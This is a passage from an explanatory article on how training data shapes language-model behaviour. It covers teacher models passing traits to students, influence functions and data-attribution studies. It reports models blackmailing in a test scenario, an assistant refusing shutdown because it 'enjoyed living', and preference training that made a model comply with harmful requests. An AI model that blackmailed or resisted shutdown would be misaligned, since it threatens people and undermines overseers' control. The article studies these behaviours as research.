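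But when they deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the traits hardly changed, so even a filter that found exactly the right examples would have failed to remove them. The model no longer had direct examples of how to handle dates or play a role, so its behaviour there came from the other 93 to 95 per cent of the answers, which Gemini had also written. Replacing the answers instead trained the model to behave differently in those situations.

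The researchers don't know exactly how the remaining answers pass on the traits. The answers could contain milder versions of the traits that a filter misses, or together they could suggest the kind of assistant that has these traits. Engels and Nanda count the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting points. They also doubt that a student simply copies its teacher, because the students questioned the date less often than their teachers did but blackmailed more often.

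They think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles and treats the test as a drama in which blackmail is the next move. If they are right, a filter for threats would target the wrong examples, because an answer written in a pirate's voice could contribute more to the blackmail than one about coercion. The blackmail rate also rose with Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that at least one of the models had refused, taken from a collection about harmful requests. Those answers made up less than 1 per cent of the data, and a safety filter would have little reason to remove a refusal.

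The blackmail results are less certain than those about the date, because they varied more between tests and almost every change to the mixture affected them. Olmo 3 may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity, so some of its good behaviour may not be a disposition it could pass on. After training on Olmo's data, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often than after training on the other answers. But even when it did notice, it was less likely to resort to blackmail, so lost ability cannot explain the whole change.

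Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Replacing the answers therefore does not fix every trait, and a developer may have to change the prompts for one trait and the teacher for another.

Deleting text worked much better for the facts about biological weapons because few of the remaining documents could supply them, whereas a way of behaving can be present in almost every answer a model writes. Increasing the share of clean data does not guarantee safety either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that training a student on 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to answer in German had no effect. When 100,000 ordinary lists were added, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained the name that marked the first set.

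When a developer uses one model to write training examples for another, knowing which model wrote them can therefore be more informative than reading them. In the Gemini experiments, students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher did, at least for blackmail and doubts about the date. A developer could test several possible teachers for unwanted traits before using any of them, without knowing which sentences carry those traits. However, a replacement teacher may pass on some other trait that nobody has thought to test for.

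## How a behaviour can be traced to particular data

Engels and Nanda could link Gemini's doubts about the date to particular answers because they replaced those answers and retrained the model. Most claims about what data did to a model rest on weaker evidence. People find stories about hostile machines in a corpus, or notice that an output resembles such a story, and infer a cause without having changed the data.

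### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a model's lentil soup recipe calls for tablespoons of salt, and someone blames the food blog with the typing error. The evidence could take five forms, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains the blog's recipe. | That the model never had a chance to learn from it. | Whether the recipe had any effect. |
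| The model's recipe closely resembles the blog's. | Coincidence, if the match is much closer than for similar unseen recipes. | Whether the model learned the mistake from another page. |
| An attribution method gives the blog's recipe a high score. | Pages that look relevant but hardly affected this prediction, if the method is accurate. | Whether the method is accurate in this case. |
| Adding the recipe to a corpus produces the mistake. | That such a recipe is too weak to cause the mistake. | Whether it was the cause in the original model. |
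| Removing the recipe and retraining takes the mistake away. | That the rest of the corpus was enough to cause it. | Whether the recipe would matter in a different corpus. |

Both kinds of retraining need a control, because any two training runs differ somewhat by chance. A researcher who removes 1,000 recipes should also do a separate run with 1,000 other recipes removed at random, and compare the results. A negative result is harder to interpret. If the model still makes the mistake after the recipe is removed, the recipe may still have contributed to it, because other pages could have been enough to cause the mistake on their own.

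Studies of the same question can differ widely in the strength of their evidence. Waight and colleagues added state media to a model's training data, but they did not remove it from a commercial model's corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* both added and removed text about AI. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on the science fiction that Anthropic blames for Claude's blackmail.

### Influence functions

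Retraining a model for every suspected document would take far too long, so researchers often estimate the result instead. The best-known method uses influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. If a model has n training items, the estimated effect of removing item z on the loss for an output q is

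change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training item, a list showing how quickly the loss on z changes as each weight changes.
- ∇L(q) is the same list for the output that the researcher wants to explain.
- H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the average training loss curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, favours changes to the weights that the rest of the data hardly resists.
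- The dot has the same meaning as in the argument about subliminal learning.

A positive result means that the model would predict q less well without z, so z helped to produce it.

For a model with a single weight, we can check the estimate by hand. Suppose four soup recipes call for 1, 1, 1 and 5 teaspoons of salt, and the model predicts the same amount, its weight, for every soup. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the weight to the average, 2. The gradient for the last recipe is 2 − 5 = −3 and the curvature is 1, so removing that recipe should change the weight by −3 ÷ 4, giving 1.25. Retraining on the other three recipes gives 1. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change by a quarter, because it calculates the effect of counting the recipe very slightly less and scales that up to complete removal. With 1,000 recipes, the error would be a thousandth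 of the change.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. For a simple handwritten-digit classifier, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neither assumption holds for large language models, because developers stop training early and many different settings of the weights work about equally well.

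Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The full Hessian for the largest would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used a much simpler table that treats the network's layers as independent, covers only one type of layer, and includes a correction that keeps the inverse stable. They also searched only part of the pretraining corpus. The resulting scores estimate how the finished model would respond to slightly more emphasis on an item if the model's weights and predictions had to stay close to their current values. The researchers point out that the scores do not estimate the effect of retraining from scratch.

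In one of their tests, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. The next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. If the scores are right, both stories about machines and stories about human survival contributed to the refusal. The team did not check this by retraining the model without either kind of story.

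### Procedures and answers

Attribution has also helped explain how models solve problems whose answers they may never have seen. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

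For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, which was asked harder questions. For the mathematical problems, the team found the answer among the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the team did find answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that ranked lower.

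The high-ranking documents more often showed how to solve such problems. For all 20 slope problems, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. This makes sense in terms of the loss, because a page with the formula helps to predict every slope problem in the corpus, while a page stating that one particular slope is 3 helps to predict very little other text.

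The 5 million documents were a sample of the corpus, so the models might have relied on rare pages outside the sample that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They checked the method by retraining on a smaller scale, where removing influential fine-tuning documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they did not repeat pretraining without the pages that show procedures, so their main result is still an estimate.

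*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) extends the finding to fine-tuning. It reports that difficult mathematics and easy programming examples improve reasoning in both subjects. Passages in which a solution explores different approaches also help, although some researchers had regarded them as wasted effort.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and chose test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For each case, they checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential were among those left out of the other model's data. With the best method, the share was 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for words like "himself"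 and at most 35 per cent for facts. A simple keyword search reached 100 per cent for "himself".

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". This supports Ruis and colleagues' conclusion that models learn from related text. But the low figure for facts means that a document stating an answer can matter without ranking near the top of the list, so the absence of answers from Ruis and colleagues' top 500 is weaker evidence than it seems.

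### When either of two copies is enough

Facts also often survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' second model, which they trained after removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Their first model, trained on all of their Wikipedia data, knew roughly 660 of the facts that the data reasonably supported. The second model lost only 261 of these. It may have guessed some of the rest, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed.

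A corpus that supports the same behaviour in several places causes trouble for any method that considers one item at a time. Suppose the blogger's recipe appears on two websites in identical form, and the model has these probabilities of writing "tablespoons" when it continues the recipe:

| Copies in the corpus | Probability of "tablespoons" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.02 |
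| 0 | 2% | 3.91 |

Removing either copy alone raises the loss by only 0.01, so a researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters. Removing both raises the loss by 3.90, and the mistake almost disappears. The two separate effects add up to only 0.02, nearly 200 times less than the effect of removing both.

Standard influence functions estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up the examples' individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that this additivity comes from the approximation, and that effects don't simply add up when the model is actually retrained. The error is not always serious. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that, for simple classifiers, the estimates usually understated a group's effect but still ranked groups in nearly the right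 order.

Behaviour appears to be harder to trace in language models. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had supplied each one. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The score for EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

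Part of the problem is that a token the model already predicts confidently produces almost no gradient. If the token's probability is p, the usual loss multiplies the gradient by 1 − p compared with a loss based on the odds. At 99 per cent, only a hundredth remains, even if that token states the fact being traced. Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Learning what these documents do as a group still requires removing them together.

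### Harmful answers in an open model

Attribution is most convincing when researchers use it to choose which data to remove and then retrain the model. Long and Paulo did this with the numbers that counted against the elephant. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) applied a similar test to emergent misalignment. They scored each token in the fine-tuning answers by how much training had raised its probability, then fine-tuned a new model without training it to predict the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, whereas leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had no effect.

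Those datasets were unusual, but Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has traced unwanted behaviour to ordinary post-training data, using models and data from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused requests such as writing a message of no more than 50 words that spreads false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied, but only if the request included an instruction about length or format.

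The researchers traced the change in four steps:

1. For 150 such requests, they compared the model's internal activity on the new, harmful answer with its activity on the earlier refusal. The average difference gave them a direction that represents the behaviour.
2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the activity on the rejected answer from the activity on the chosen one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction from the first step.
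4. They removed or changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting model.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78 per cent but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The answers came from twenty models, and leaving out the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using a language model to read every pair. The cheaper ranking also worked better, except when the team removed only a few pairs.

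This is strong evidence that the 30,000 pairs together caused much of the problem, but it does not show which of them mattered. More than a third of the behaviour remained after their removal.

A second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), tried to predict such changes before training. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts in each answer in Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They then looked for groups of concepts that were more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, these differences accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the model's use of each group changed after training. The figure was 58 per cent for predictions about particular kinds of prompt.

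Some agreement is expected, because preference training is meant to make answers more like the chosen ones. The team also measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, which is easier than predicting behaviour in new situations. Still, the method found learned behaviours that nobody had thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that one group of pairs taught the model to write stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

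To correct a behaviour, the researchers could remove examples or change what training rewards:

new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Preference training had made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. On four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, changing the reward was the method that most consistently restored or strengthened refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests. It also kept much of the general improvement from preference training.

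Narrower behaviours were harder to correct. The team tried to reduce four of them, including flattery in answers about dubious physics and invented web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The model still wrote some of the objectionable fan fiction after the team filtered out the matching preference pairs. The team then found many more such stories in the data for an earlier training stage, so the removed pairs were not the only source.

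Some behaviours may not come from any small set of examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a test with 25,000 fine-tuning examples for an Olmo 3 model. Researchers removed the highest-scoring examples for each behaviour and compared the result with removing examples at random. If almost any helpful answers make a model act like an assistant, and the behaviour comes with that role, deleting a few thousand of them will make little difference.

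### Why few people can run the test

Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, the training procedure and saved versions of the model from before and after each stage. For a closed model, outsiders can usually show only that some public text resembles its output, because they can't calculate gradients without the weights or score documents they don't have. Few developers who publish weights also release the training data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but outsiders can then only add data, not remove data the model was already trained on.

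Even the developer may find removal too expensive. To change the preference pairs, it can start from the model saved just before preference training. To remove a document from pretraining, it has to repeat everything from the point where the document first appeared, including all later stages. It may also have to do so several times, because chance differences between runs can hide a small effect. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of just 50 training examples on the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers trained one full model and 50 models that each lacked one example, and repeated this 50 times, which required

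50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

Scores from one widely used attribution method correlated with the results at only 0.36. Testing for redundancy would take many more runs, since even 50 examples form 1,225 pairs. Ruis and colleagues estimate that using attribution to rank an entire pretraining corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining.

Researchers therefore usually retrain small models, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, and hope that the results apply to larger ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) cites evidence that data tend to affect small and large models similarly. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the examples that cause the most misalignment differ between models. Likewise, in Grosse and colleagues' shutdown test, the large model's most influential passages could not be predicted from the small model's.
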